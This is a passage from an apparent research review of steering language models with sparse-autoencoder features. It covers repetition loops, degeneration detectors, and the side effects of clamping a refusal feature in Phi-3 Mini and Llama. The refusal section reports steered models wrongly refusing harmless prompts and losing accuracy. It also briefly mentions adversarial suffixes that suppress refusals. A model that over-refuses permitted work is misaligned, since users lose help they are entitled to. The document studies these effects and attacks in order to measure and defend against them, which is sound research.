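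This is some evidence against the guess, mentioned earlier in connection with Claude, that a single feature needs an extreme value because the features that usually activate with it are missing. The evidence isn't strong, because the search used a noisy score and may have missed better combinations. The features may also be redundant, as Louapre points out, since those in layers 15 and 19 share several of their top example texts. Steering at layer 15 also affects layer 19, and may already activate the feature there.

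### Why the text repeats

A plausible explanation for the collapse is a feedback loop. Steering adds the same push at every token, whether or not the model has just mentioned the tower, and this makes the target word likely to appear. Language models tend to continue patterns in the preceding text, so once the word appears, it becomes likelier still. Each repetition strengthens the pattern and makes further repetition more likely.

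The first step is true by construction, and the published outputs show the second. Evidence for the third comes from unsteered models. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 analysis by Zhu and colleagues of how repetition reinforces itself, and work by Vaidya and colleagues that traced token copying to particular attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information between tokens. It is still conjecture that the push and the copying combine to cause collapse under steering.

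Yao and colleagues found that some features cause much more repetition than others. They tested GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the layers that contributed most to repeating a word, they activated the features one by one and labelled a feature a "repetition feature" if the resulting text had a repeat score of at least 0.4. The score is a weighted share of words that occur more than once. The table shows the results of raising or deactivating all of a layer's repetition features together, for questions that ask for a list.

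| Model and layer | Unsteered | Repetition features raised | As many other features raised | Repetition features deactivated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 9 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 24 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.19 |

The increases in repetition are partly circular evidence, because the researchers chose these features for producing repetitive text when raised. The control may also be weak, because the paper describes the strength both as a fixed value of 2 and as up to twice the feature's original activation. Under the second description, an inactive feature would stay inactive. Deactivation is the better test because the researchers didn't use it to select the features. It reduced repetition on the list questions but hardly at all on ordinary factual ones, where Llama's score went from 0.19 to 0.17.

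The features that turned up on more than one set of questions related to names, times and mathematics. So a "repetition feature" could be an ordinary feature for names whose direction promotes a few tokens so strongly that the model keeps writing them, rather than a feature that represents repetition. The experiments can't distinguish these two possibilities, and they don't show whether steering with the Eiffel Tower feature activates any repetition features.

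Louapre's results suggest that the steering push itself causes much of the repetition. "E" is the first token of "Eiffel", and a model copying an earlier "Eiffel" would follow it with "iff". The steered model instead starts the name again at every token, as if the push had overridden what it had just written. Louapre's surprise measure also suggests that context alone doesn't keep the loops going. If it did, the unsteered model should predict highly repetitive answers easily, but surprise rose with repetition (a correlation of 0.53). This is weak evidence, because greater steering strength increases both surprise and repetition, and the average surprise includes text before the loop.

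One could separate the two causes by stopping the steering once the target word has appeared and checking whether the loop continues. Louapre plans to try steering only the prompt or only the answer, but hasn't reported results.

### The "sweet spot" in other studies

The term "sweet spot" comes from Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), which tested 29 Claude 3 Sonnet features related to social bias and politics. It tested nine steering strengths from −20 to 20 and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For all 29 features, accuracy stayed fairly stable between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range.

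Louapre's window for one feature was narrow, unlike the range that fits every feature. The difference in tests probably explains part of this, since a multiple-choice answer is too short to fall into a loop. The units also differ. Anthropic's earlier work used strengths of 5 to 10 times a feature's maximum activation, which Louapre calculated would be about 25 to 50 for his feature, but anything above 20 almost always gave gibberish. His best value was only 1.8 times the maximum, and he couldn't explain why Claude tolerated more. A multiple of the maximum activation doesn't measure the size of the push relative to the hidden state, so Claude may have received a relatively smaller push.

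Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, object that a model could also keep its accuracy because steering with a feature does very little. MMLU alone can't rule this out, but Anthropic also found clear effects inside the range. Moving an anti-abortion feature from −5 to 5 raised the selection of anti-abortion answers by 50 per cent. Some effects were unwanted. Steering with a feature for awareness of gender bias raised the gender bias score by 10 per cent and the age bias score by 13 per cent, and neither increase is visible in the MMLU curve.

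Ronge and colleagues tried to replicate Anthropic's steering on Llama 3.1 8B, with SAEs for all 32 layers. Steering worked in many of their examples but depended heavily on details such as the strength and the prompt. With a feature for tennis, the model completed "My favorite sport is" with soccer at a strength of 1 and with tennis at 2. With a feature for coffee's effects on health, it gave coffee as the favourite drink at 5 and hot tea at 6, and by 8 the syntax had started to break down. A feature labelled "Morocco" made the model name Morocco when asked for a North African country, but in a text about someone's day it only made "morning" more frequent.

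The most useful comparison in The Eiffel Tower Llama covers three features from different layers, all automatically labeled "references to coffee". The model had to continue "My favorite drink is", which it normally completes with a margarita.

| Strength | Layer 6 | Layer 19 | Layer 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Loops of "coffee" | Fluent text about coffee | Still a margarita |
| 10 | Lists of coffee words | Fluent text about coffee | Fluent text about coffee |
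| 20 | Disconnected words | Readable but odd | Fluent text about coffee |
| 30 | Fragments and symbols | Lists such as "beans" and "shops" | Readable, with "coffees" repeated |
| 50 | Fragments in several scripts | Lists of coffee words | Loops of "Coffe" |

The usable range of steering strengths is higher in later layers, as expected if it depends on the size of the hidden state. By Louapre's estimate, half the typical length of the hidden state would be about 3 at layer 6, 10 at layer 19 and 15 at layer 29. These values match the usable range only roughly, since the layer-29 feature still gave readable text at 30, and the two studies used different SAEs and different versions of the model. The effect of a given strength also differs between features in the same layer. At a strength of 20, one café-related feature in layer 18 produced a sensible paragraph about working in a café, while another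 coffee feature in that layer produced strings of initials.

These loops occurred even though Ronge and colleagues penalised tokens for each earlier use, so strong steering can outweigh such a penalty. The layer-19 lists include "beans", "grounds", "break", "shop" and "table", which all commonly follow "coffee". The direction may make the model act as if it has just written "coffee", much as the "primary" feature of Arad and colleagues led to endless repetitions of "school".

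The replication has no scores or error bars, only single short continuations generated with a fixed random seed, so it shows that steering can fail in these ways but not how often.

The three coffee features also show that a steering score taken at one strength can mislead, because the best feature depends on the strength. The layer-19 feature is clearly the best of the three at a strength of 5, and the layer-29 feature is the best at 30. Each feature has a curve of target effect against damage, and a single score is one point on that curve. A fairer comparison would test each feature at several strengths and compare target effects at the same degeneration rate. The real estate features in SAEScientist-Bench have only one published point each. At a lower strength, feature 84434, which often produced degenerate text, might have kept most of its effect, or it might have lost that effect before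 the text recovered.

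## Collapsed text that repetition detectors miss in the steering-grid experiments

Comparing features at the same degeneration rate requires a detector that recognises collapsed text. Researchers often use simple rules that look for loops, and these can miss obvious damage. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) found this in their own results for *Pairwise matrices for sparse autoencoders*. The first version, from May 2026, reported that steering with one feature gave a model a fluent new voice. For a revised version, they measured how varied the vocabulary was and concluded that only a minority of the answers were fully coherent.

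### Features ranked by contrast

The experiments used three chat models, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. When asked what fascinates them, all three use a narrow vocabulary. Qwen repeatedly mentions consciousness, existence and reality, while Gemma mostly answers that it is an AI and not a human. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen collected answers to 20 introspective prompts and 20 practical ones, such as requests for recipes. They listed the nouns that appeared in at least 20 per cent of the introspective answers but at most 5 per cent of the practical ones.

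To find the features behind this vocabulary, they compared introspective answers with the listed nouns (A), introspective answers without them (B) and practical answers (C). If $\bar{a}_A$ is a feature's average activation in group A, and likewise for B and C, its contrast score is

$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\bar{a}_A - \bar{a}_B) + z(\bar{a}_A - \bar{a}_C)\right]$$

Here $z$ converts a difference into standard deviations above the average for all features in the dictionary. A feature whose two differences are 10 and 20 standard deviations above average scores 15.

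The contrast score measures selectivity, but unlike AUROC it depends on the size of the activations. A feature that fires strongly on a few answers in group A can outrank one that fires weakly on all of them, even if the weaker feature separates the groups perfectly. The practical prompts also covered little beyond cooking and vehicles, so a high score is weak evidence of selectivity on other texts.

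Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then steered with features from the top 50, adding a multiple of each feature's unit-length decoder direction at every token. They tested a grid of conditions, varying the strength and which features they steered together. A typical check of a feature's label tests one feature at one strength, which is only one cell of this grid.

### Four signals of coherence

The loop-and-length detector flags an answer that is shorter than 20 characters, repeats a word at least six times in a row, or repeats a character at least 21 times in a row. The invented answer about cats, which ended in "cat cat cat cat cat", would pass because the word appears only five times in a row. An endless "cat, cat, cat" would also pass because the word-repetition rule allows only spaces between the repeated words.

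Lexical diversity is based on the number of different words divided by the total number of words. The cat answer has 7 different words out of 13, or 0.54. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen divide the average ratio for steered answers by the average for unsteered answers to the same prompts, so a value of 0.5 means the steered answers are half as varied as the unsteered ones. Longer texts score lower because common words recur, so the comparison works best between answers of similar length.

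The third signal is the share of intact answers. An intact answer repeats no five-word sequence and has a ratio of different words to total words of at least 0.60. These thresholds were chosen by inspection, without human ratings. Recipes and instructions often fail the test even when nothing is wrong with them, because lists tend to repeat phrases.

The last signal, which Louapre called "surprise", is the average negative log-likelihood per token under the unsteered model. It is meant to be high for broken text, because the unsteered model should assign such text a low probability.

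### No flagged answers, but only 12 of 96 intact

Feature 26221 in Qwen looked like a feature for AI disclaimers, because many of the answers that activated it most strongly began with phrases such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered with it on eight questions about the model's identity and generated 12 answers to each question at each steering strength.

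| Strength | Answers with a disclaimer | Flagged by the detector | Diversity relative to unsteered | Intact answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 3.1% | 10.4% | 0.58 | 28 of 96 |
| −500 | 72.9% | 0% | 0.94 | 86 of 96 |
| 0 | 87.5% | 0% | 1 | 89 of 96 |
| +500 | 34.4% | 0% | 0.46 | 12 of 96 |
| +1,000 | 0% | 2.1% | 0.16 | 0 of 96 |

At +500 a contemplative voice replaces the disclaimers, and one answer describes the model as "deep in contemplation and introspection". Only 12 of the 96 answers are intact, and the vocabulary is less than half as varied as before. The text reuses the same phrases but stays grammatical, and none of the three rules can catch this. Judged by the detector alone, the result therefore looks ideal, with a large change in content and no degeneration. At +1,000 no answer is intact, yet the detector flags only two.

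Steering with a vector of equal length in the opposite direction did little harm to the text but had little effect on the disclaimers. No tested strength produced a large change while leaving the text mostly intact.

The repetition detector also missed collapsed text when steering used three features at once. At +500, philosophical words appeared in 32 of 36 answers to practical prompts, compared with 1 of 36 without steering. The detector flagged none of the steered answers, although their diversity was 0.35 and none was intact. The steering would therefore have looked completely successful if only target effect and flagged loops had been reported.

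Feature 2932, labelled as a feature for metaphysical questions, failed in a more obvious way. At +1,000, the detector flagged 88.9 per cent of answers, and the flagged answers were loops or word salad. The share of answers with philosophical words fell from 48.6 to 1.4 per cent because the text had collapsed, though the drop alone could be mistaken for another change of voice. Anyone who steers to remove a concept should check for collapse, since broken text usually doesn't contain the concept either.

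Gemma's feature 3997 also looked like a disclaimer feature. At −200, the model spoke as "we" in all 36 introspective answers, up from 5.6 per cent, and disclaimers fell from 97.2 to 61.1 per cent. The detector flagged none of the answers, diversity was 0.98, and 32 of the 36 were intact, so steering doesn't always lower diversity. At −400, however, diversity fell to 0.36 and none of the answers was intact, but the detector flagged only 13.9 per cent of them.

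Llama's text was more varied with steering than without. At a strength of +10, diversity on the practical prompts was 1.09, but 50 to 80 per cent of the answers, depending on the prompt, took on the vocabulary of science and AI. A recipe written in that vocabulary may be fluent but useless, so lexical diversity can't replace a preservation rating.

### Predictable loops and unfamiliar text

A likelihood check misses a different kind of collapsed text. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen searched their 50 highest-ranked Qwen features for changes of voice, using a rule fixed in advance. The steered answers had to lose the feature's usual vocabulary, pass the loop detector and remain reasonably likely under the unsteered model. After 12,000 answers, only feature 21165 qualified. Its steered text consisted of strings such as ", I, as, have, no, personal, feelings". Fewer than a tenth of the words were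 distinct, but the average negative log-likelihood was 0.41, close to the unsteered value of 0.33.

They conclude that likelihood "runs backwards", because recycled phrases are predictable and a real change of voice is not. The evidence supports the claim about recycled phrases better than the claim about voice. The test rejected the two sets of answers with the largest change in vocabulary, about seven times the unsteered level. Rejecting both may well have been right, because one came from the disclaimer feature at +500, which had left few answers intact on the identity questions, and automated reviewers judged the other degenerate.

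Louapre's finding that surprise rose with repetition is also evidence against a simple reversal. Likelihood seems to measure how familiar the text is, and collapsed text can be familiar or strange. When the researchers steered with three features together, the loops at +1,000 would have seemed healthier than the text at +500 if judged by likelihood alone. The average negative log-likelihood was 1.84 at +500, where the detector flagged no answers, and 1.33 at +1,000, where it flagged every answer. Without steering, it was 0.32.

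The reviewers also examined the ten sets of Qwen answers whose vocabulary had changed most while still passing an improved detector, and called all ten degenerate. They had been instructed to reject by default, which makes their unanimous verdict weaker evidence. But separate labellers, who did not know which answers came from steering, described the steered text as looping or repetitive in eight of the ten cases. One of the ten sets came from feature 22082, which the paper elsewhere describes as staying coherent. At +500, this feature had put philosophical words into 98.6 per cent of answers, with no answers flagged.

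### Three features suppressed together

In another part of the grid, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered Qwen with negative strengths on three introspective and three practical prompts, using the disclaimer feature, a feature for philosophy of mind (29108) and a feature for wonder and the cosmos (4405). They report that suppressing a single feature at −500 left the practical answers intact. Suppressing all three at −500 produced text that was laid out like an answer but had little of the content. A tomato soup recipe was titled "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY" and gave its quantities as "Vc. 100+". Instructions for changing a tyre turned into "Clamp Clamp (CCL)".

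The loop detector flagged only 3 of the 72 answers, so the researchers wrote another detector for this placeholder text. It matches at least two capitalised codes in brackets or a single quantity such as "Vc. 100+", and it flagged 7 of the 72.

The comparison with single features is less fair than it looks, because three pushes of 500 add up to a much longer push than one. The researchers scaled each direction to length 1, and the three are close to right angles, with pairwise cosines of −0.018, 0.236 and 0.110. Their sum therefore has length

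$$\sqrt{3 + 2\,(-0.018 + 0.236 + 0.110)} \approx 1.91$$

At a strength of 500, the joint push has a length of about 956, so the right comparison is a single feature at 1,000, not 500.

Two numbers describe how far such a push moves the hidden state. The norm ratio compares its length after and before steering, and the cosine measures how much its direction has changed. Near the end of the prompt and during the answer, Qwen's hidden state has a typical length (norm) of 840. If a push of 1,000 is at right angles to it, Pythagoras' theorem gives

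$$\text{norm ratio} = \frac{\sqrt{840^2 + 1000^2}}{840} \approx 1.55 \qquad \text{cosine} = \frac{840}{\sqrt{840^2 + 1000^2}} \approx 0.64$$

It is reasonable to assume right angles, because in a space with so many dimensions almost any random direction is nearly perpendicular to a given state. The measured values are close to the calculated ones. However, the result depends on which tokens are used to average the hidden state's length. The average over the whole prompt, including the special tokens of the chat format, is 1,577, and the same calculation then gives a norm ratio of only 1.18. Two researchers could therefore describe the same push as 63 or 119 per cent of the hidden state's length.

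As a control, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered with 50 random directions at the same length as the single feature:

| Measure | Philosophy feature at −1,000 | Three features at −500 | Random directions at −1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm ratio | 1.57 | 1.51 | 1.58 |
| Cosine | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Placeholder text | 1 of 90 | 7 of 72 | 6 of 2,400 |
| Flagged by the loop detector | 4.4% | 4.2% | 8.5% |
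| Diversity | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Intact answers | 1.1% | 11.1% | 13.2% |

Placeholder text was far more common under joint suppression than under pushes in random directions, and reading the flagged answers widens the gap. All seven from joint suppression really were placeholder text. Of the six from random directions, three were ordinary uses of brackets such as "fiscal year (FY)", two were loops and one was borderline. Different prompts don't explain the gap, since on the recipe prompt alone the counts were 4 of 12 for joint suppression and 2 of 400 for random directions. The difference between joint suppression and the single feature is less certain, with only one flagged answer in 90 for the single feature.

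Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that loss of coherence depends on the pattern of directions, not the size of the push. The Qwen data don't fully support this. All three conditions lost at least a third of their lexical diversity, and the loop detector flagged random pushes twice as often as joint suppression. The direction determined the kind of damage more clearly than the amount of damage. The placeholder detector is also biased towards their conclusion, because its "Vc." rule evidently comes from the joint-suppression answers. A detector built around the oddities of the random-push answers might have given the opposite result.

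### Control triples with other kinds of damage

Any three features might produce placeholder text when suppressed together, so the researchers also tested five triples of unrelated features that were active in the practical answers and had contrast scores near zero. Each triple's summed direction was nearly as long as the original triple's, so the pushes at −500 were almost equal in size.

| Features suppressed | Placeholder text | Flagged by the loop detector | Diversity |
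|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy, disclaimer, wonder | 7 of 72 | 4.2% | 0.56 |
| 2168, 4317, 9334 | 0 of 72 | 8.3% | 0.77 |
| 4398, 6177, 8095 | 0 of 72 | 8.3% | 0.39 |
| 2275, 5354, 32569 | 0 of 72 | 15.3% | 0.69 |
| 173, 2898, 4306 | 0 of 72 | 27.8% | 0.30 |
| 4138, 16375, 19547 | 0 of 72 | 54.2% | 1.17 |

None of the 360 control answers contained placeholder text, but the loop detector flagged every control triple more often than the original. In the last triple, the detector flagged more than half of the answers, even though their average diversity was higher than normal. Some of those answers may have been very short, since a short answer triggers the length rule and has little room for repetition. Here the detector picked up something that the diversity measure did not, the opposite of what happened with the disclaimer feature.

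The control triples weaken the paper's explanation of the placeholder text. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen argue that each of the three original features can stand in for the others, and that the model needs at least some of them to give an answer concrete content. But suppressing the unrelated triples also damaged the text. Unless the philosophy feature's decoder direction is unusually long, a strength of −500 also pushes the hidden state far past the point where the feature is gone, because its average activation was only 11.87 higher in introspective answers than in practical ones. Zero-ablation would be a better test of whether the model needs these features to write a recipe.

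The random control gave clearer results on the other two models. On Gemma, the detector flagged 58.3 per cent of practical answers when three features were steered together at +200, compared with 1.7 per cent for random pushes of equal length. With feature 3997 alone, it flagged none at +200 but 38.9 per cent at +400, a slightly longer push than that of the three features together. The size of the push may therefore explain at least part of the joint effect.

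The Llama experiment tested this directly:

| Llama, practical prompts | Flagged by the loop detector | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Three features at −10 | 20.8% | 0.30 |
| One feature at −10 | 0% | 0.80 |
| One feature at −17.9, equal in length to the joint push | 12.5% | 0.27 |
| Random directions at −17.9 | 0% | 0.90 |

When the pushes were equally long, one feature reduced diversity as much as three did, while random directions did very little harm. With positive strengths, however, the three features reduced diversity to 0.42, compared with 0.79 for one feature with an equally long push. The detector flagged nothing in either case.

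When steering a model, a random control measures only the damage that adding any vector of that length would cause. A feature's own direction can cause much more damage, perhaps because later layers respond more strongly to directions that the model uses. A strength that is harmless for random directions may therefore be too high for a feature.

### Filters built for single sentences

Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, used stricter filters. They steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B towards particular verb tenses and aspects, such as the past or the progressive, with directions learned from labelled sentences instead of SAE features. An output counts as degenerate if it has no verb or fails any of these limits:

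- Fewer than 25 per cent of single words are repeats.
- Fewer than 30 per cent of two-word sequences are repeats.
- Fewer than 20 per cent of four-word sequences are repeats.
- The combined diversity of two-, three- and four-word sequences is above 0.5. This is the product of the shares that are not repeats.

The filters would catch the cat answer, in which 6 of the 13 words are repeats. They would probably also catch the recycled phrases that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's detector missed. Placeholder text is harder to catch, because a long recipe full of invented codes passes the verb rule if it contains a single verb.

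These limits suit the short sentences in this study but could fail badly on longer text. Coherent answers from Gemma in the steering-grid experiments had a ratio of distinct words to total words of about 0.67, so roughly a third of their words were repeats. If the two studies count words the same way, the single-word limit would reject a typical coherent answer. A threshold needs checking on unsteered text of the same length and type before it is used on steered text.

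Klerings and colleagues also combine success and degeneration in an efficacy score, which is the share of outputs that express the intended tense or aspect and are not degenerate. This is useful because the share can't be calculated from separate success and degeneration rates. If 60 per cent of outputs hit the target and 40 per cent are degenerate, the efficacy score could be anywhere from 20 to 60 per cent, depending on how many of the degenerate outputs also hit the target.

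Even this score misses a change of topic. When asked for a sentence, Llama normally wrote about a new policy on employee background checks, but when steered towards the past tense it wrote about a sunny wedding day. In another task, the model had to repeat "He has thought about this", and with steering it wrote "He had not thought about anything else". That sentence is fluent and in the right tense, but it doesn't follow the instruction.

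### A judge that flagged half of the unsteered text

A language model can check for many kinds of failure at once, though a broad definition of failure may also cover much of the unsteered text. For the art installation described in *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.2-3B continue a Joseph Conrad novella, with its output fed back as input. They steered it between calm and storm with a vector computed from passages that one of the artists had rated. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite then judged passages of about 150 tokens from runs of 529 steps.

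| Method | Passages judged degenerate |
|---|---|
| No steering | 50% |
| Prompting | 44% |
| Steering with one candidate per step | 65% |
| Steering with the best of eight candidates | 58% |

The share of ruined text in the last row is 8 percentage points higher than for the unsteered model in the first row, compared with an increase of 15 points for the simpler method. Without the first row, the last would suggest that steering had ruined more than half of the text.

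The unsteered rate is high partly because the judge's definition of degeneration includes leaving the story's world and speaking as an AI assistant. A fluent scene with twin moons and new characters counts as degenerate, although many other studies would treat it as a failure of preservation. The judge is instructed not to count a passage as degenerate for beginning or ending mid-sentence, whereas GPT-4o in SAEScientist-Bench could flag an answer as too truncated to use.

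Long runs also make degeneration worse. The judge rated 82 per cent of unsteered continuations clean when the ten preceding passages were all clean, but only 28 per cent when all ten were degenerate. This supports the idea that collapsed text makes further collapse more likely, and it means that rates from long runs aren't comparable with rates from single answers.

Wei and colleagues also trained linear probes to recognise degenerate text from hidden states. A probe whose only examples of good text were the model's own clean passages classified 70 per cent of Conrad's prose as degenerate. It had apparently learned to classify unfamiliar writing as degenerate, as a likelihood test can. To fix this, they added Conrad's paragraphs to the examples of good text.

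Even the improved probe could mislead. The researchers built steering vectors meant to move the model away from degeneration, and the probe's scores suggested that strong steering worked, but the judge's ratings showed the text getting worse. On continuations of degenerate passages, the share of text rated clean fell from 78 per cent at the lowest strength to 10 per cent at the highest, compared with 83 per cent without steering. The probe reads the same hidden states that the vector changes, so steering can improve the probe's score without improving the text. A degeneration detector should assess the text itself, preferably with a method not used to choose the steering direction or strength.

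### What to report about degeneration

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen recommend checking lexical diversity whenever a result depends on a loop detector alone. That would have caught their own mistake, but the control triples and the placeholder text show that diversity isn't enough either. A useful report on degeneration would include:

- the length of the push and the typical length of the hidden state, with the tokens used for the average
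- the prompts, the length limit and the sampling settings, all of which affect repetition
- the exact rule for each kind of failure, with separate counts for loops, recycled phrases, fragments and nonsense
- the same counts for unsteered answers to the same prompts and for matched random directions
- the share of answers that show the target concept and are also intact
- a separate score for following the instruction.

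Counts such as "12 of 96" are better than bare percentages because readers can calculate the uncertainty from them. Someone should also read a random sample of the answers that no detector flagged, without knowing which came from steering. The strings of commas from feature 21165 passed every automatic test, and the researchers recognised them as nonsense only when they looked at the text.

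## What clamping a refusal feature costs on other tasks

A steered model can write fluent, varied text and still have lost much of its ability to do arithmetic. O'Brien and colleagues found this in 2024 when they tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft chat model, refuse harmful requests more often. Their paper, *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, was one of the first to check carefully how clamping an SAE feature affects unrelated tasks.

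### Finding a refusal feature

The SAE has 24,576 features and reads the hidden state after the model's sixth layer. To find candidate refusal features, the researchers asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and listed the 52 features that fired on at least two tokens of its refusal. They clamped these features to 12, one at a time, and counted refusals on 250 prompts from Wild Guard, a test set of safe and unsafe requests, many framed as role play or hypothetical scenarios.

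Without steering, the model refused 57.5 per cent of the unsafe prompts. Only 13 of the 52 features raised that rate, so firing during a refusal was weak evidence that a feature could cause one.

Feature 22373 raised refusals of unsafe prompts most, to 97 per cent, and the researchers chose it for their main experiment. But it also raised refusals of safe prompts from 5.8 to 65 per cent. The gap between the two rates, which measures how well the model tells unsafe prompts from safe ones, shrank from 52 points to 32, so much of the feature's effect was to make the model refuse more prompts whether or not they were safe. With the runner-up, feature 20528, the gap grew to 66 points.

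### Refusals gained and accuracy lost

The full evaluation added four tests. XSTest includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. MMLU is the multiple-choice knowledge test that Anthropic also used, TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and GSM8K consists of school arithmetic problems. The last column of the table shows results for the unsteered model with a system prompt, here a standing instruction to avoid harmful content.

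| Percentage | Unsteered | 22373 at 10 | 22373 at 12 | 20528 at 12 | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused, Wild Guard | 58.3 | 90.7 | 96.0 | 79.1 | 69.5 |
| Safe prompts refused, Wild Guard | 6.0 | 40.6 | 68.4 | 19.5 | 18.1 |
| Safe prompts refused, XSTest | 21.6 | 36.4 | 45.6 | 34.4 | 55.2 |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8 | 58.6 | 36.0 | 57.5 | 68.0 |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.0 | 60.1 | 53.8 | 55.2 | 67.2 |
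| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 | 76.9 | 83.5 |

The last few points of target effect came with by far the largest losses on other tasks. Raising the clamp on feature 22373 from 10 to 12 added 5 points of refusals on unsafe prompts, but it also added 28 points of refusals on safe ones and lowered MMLU by 23 points and GSM8K by 34. The model then scored 36 on MMLU, where guessing gets about 25 per cent because each question has four options, so it had lost three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

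The paper describes features 22373 and 20528 as performing similarly, which is hard to reconcile with a 41-point difference in their GSM8K scores at the same clamp value. Clamping feature 20528 lowered the score far less, but it also led the model to refuse fewer unsafe prompts.

Accuracy dropped even more sharply in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Raising the clamp on its feature 28305 from 2.5 to 3 increased refusals of unsafe prompts from 80.0 to 82.2 per cent but cut GSM8K accuracy from 60.7 to 7.1 per cent. MMLU accuracy fell only from 59.1 to 53.1 per cent, so anyone who tested only multiple-choice questions would have missed most of the loss.

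### Why fluent answers can be wrong

The researchers found no refusals in the benchmark answers, so refusals don't explain the low scores. Accuracy also fell in subjects that aren't sensitive, from 81 to 27 per cent in world history and from 71 to 37 per cent in conceptual physics. On MMLU, the steered model picked option C far more often than any other.

In one GSM8K question, a building has 15 floors with 8 flats each, and three quarters of the flats are occupied. The correct number of empty flats is 30, but the steered model answered 270. Neither the repetition detectors nor a fluency judge would flag that answer.

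O'Brien and colleagues don't know what causes the loss. One plausible reason fluency survives longer than accuracy is that a sentence usually has many acceptable next words, while a sum has one right answer and an early mistake spoils every later step. Clamping the feature could then distort the input to later layers enough to ruin a calculation but leave the grammar intact.

Clamping other features can also damage performance. Feature 216, another of the 52 candidates, makes the model talk about philosophy, and clamping it could lower the benchmark scores even more than clamping the refusal feature. The model discussed Kant and the "noumenal" self when asked how to end a mobile subscription, and named Alan Turing as the creator of the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles when asked for their email address. It still gave the correct location of the United Nations headquarters.

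### Steering every prompt or only the unsafe ones

On an arithmetic problem there is nothing to refuse, so a refusal clamp can do harm there but no good. O'Brien and colleagues therefore tried switching it on only when a separate classifier judged the prompt unsafe:

| Percentage | Unsteered | Always clamped to 12 | Clamped only on unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused, Wild Guard | 58.3 | 96.0 | 85.9 |
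| Safe prompts refused, Wild Guard | 6.0 | 68.4 | 9.1 |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8 | 36.0 | 66.2 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5 | 35.6 | 84.7 |

The difference matters more when unsafe prompts are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 prompts are unsafe and the Wild Guard rates apply. The permanent clamp stops about 4 more unsafe requests than the unsteered model and wrongly refuses about 617 more safe ones. The conditional clamp stops about 3 more and wrongly refuses about 30.

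The result probably makes the method look slightly better than it is, because the classifier that controls the clamp is the same fine-tuned model that judges whether a Wild Guard answer is a refusal, and its developers also made the test set. The clamp is not applied to unsafe prompts that the classifier misses, and an attacker can try to fool the classifier.

A simpler idea is to multiply the feature's activation instead of fixing it, so that the steering depends on how active the feature already is, but this failed. With a factor of 100, almost nothing changed except that refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose from 21.6 to 32.8 per cent. With a factor of 500, MMLU accuracy fell to 1.8 per cent, far below guessing, so the model can rarely have given a valid letter. The researchers conclude that the feature is present in harmless benchmark questions. But they multiplied the encoder's score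 before the SAE selected the 32 largest scores, so the factor may also have activated the feature where it would normally have stayed off.

### Three things called preservation

Papers use "preservation" for at least three different things, and a steered model can keep one while losing another.

| What should stay the same | Example of failure | Measures that catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Following the present instruction | A question about a phone contract gets an answer about Kant | A judge's rating of the answer against the instruction, or a program that checks it |
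| Abilities on unrelated tasks | The model finds 270 empty flats instead of 30 | Benchmarks with known answers, such as MMLU and GSM8K |
| Other behaviours | The model refuses to explain how to kill a Python process | Tests of wrongful refusals, compliance with harmful requests, and social bias |

The preservation rating in SAEScientist-Bench belongs in the first row. A judge that checks only whether an answer is on topic, as in *AxBench*, would not penalize the 270 flats. The XSTest judge would not either, because it counts any direct attempt at an answer as compliance, however inaccurate. An arithmetic score would not show that the model now refuses harmless questions about computers.

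All of these measures need the unsteered model as a baseline. Phi-3 Mini refused 21.6 per cent of the harmless XSTest prompts before anyone steered it, so a steered rate of 45.6 per cent means an increase of 24 points. If the method passes on the SAE's reconstruction without the error term, the unedited reconstruction is needed too:

| Phi-3 Mini, accuracy in per cent | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
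|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.8 | 65.0 | 82.5 |
| Unedited reconstruction | 66.5 | 66.3 | 85.7 |
| Features 22373 and 20528 both clamped to 4 | 65.8 | 66.0 | 84.5 |

The bottom row comes from a test against prompts with machine-optimised suffixes that suppress refusals. The mild double clamp cut the success rate of these attacks from 53.8 to 13.0 per cent. The clamped model scored 3 points lower on MMLU and 2 points higher on GSM8K than the original model, but about 1 point lower on both than the reconstruction. Whether the clamp seems to improve or harm arithmetic therefore depends on the baseline.

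It is unclear which baseline is right for these results. According to the paper, the main set-up adds the error term back, so the first two rows should be identical. Either the researchers left the error out of the reconstruction test or the difference is evaluation noise. The same doubt applies to the conditional clamp, whose benchmark scores are closer to the reconstruction's than to the original model's, even though safe prompts supposedly bypass the SAE.

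### Auto Steer on exam questions

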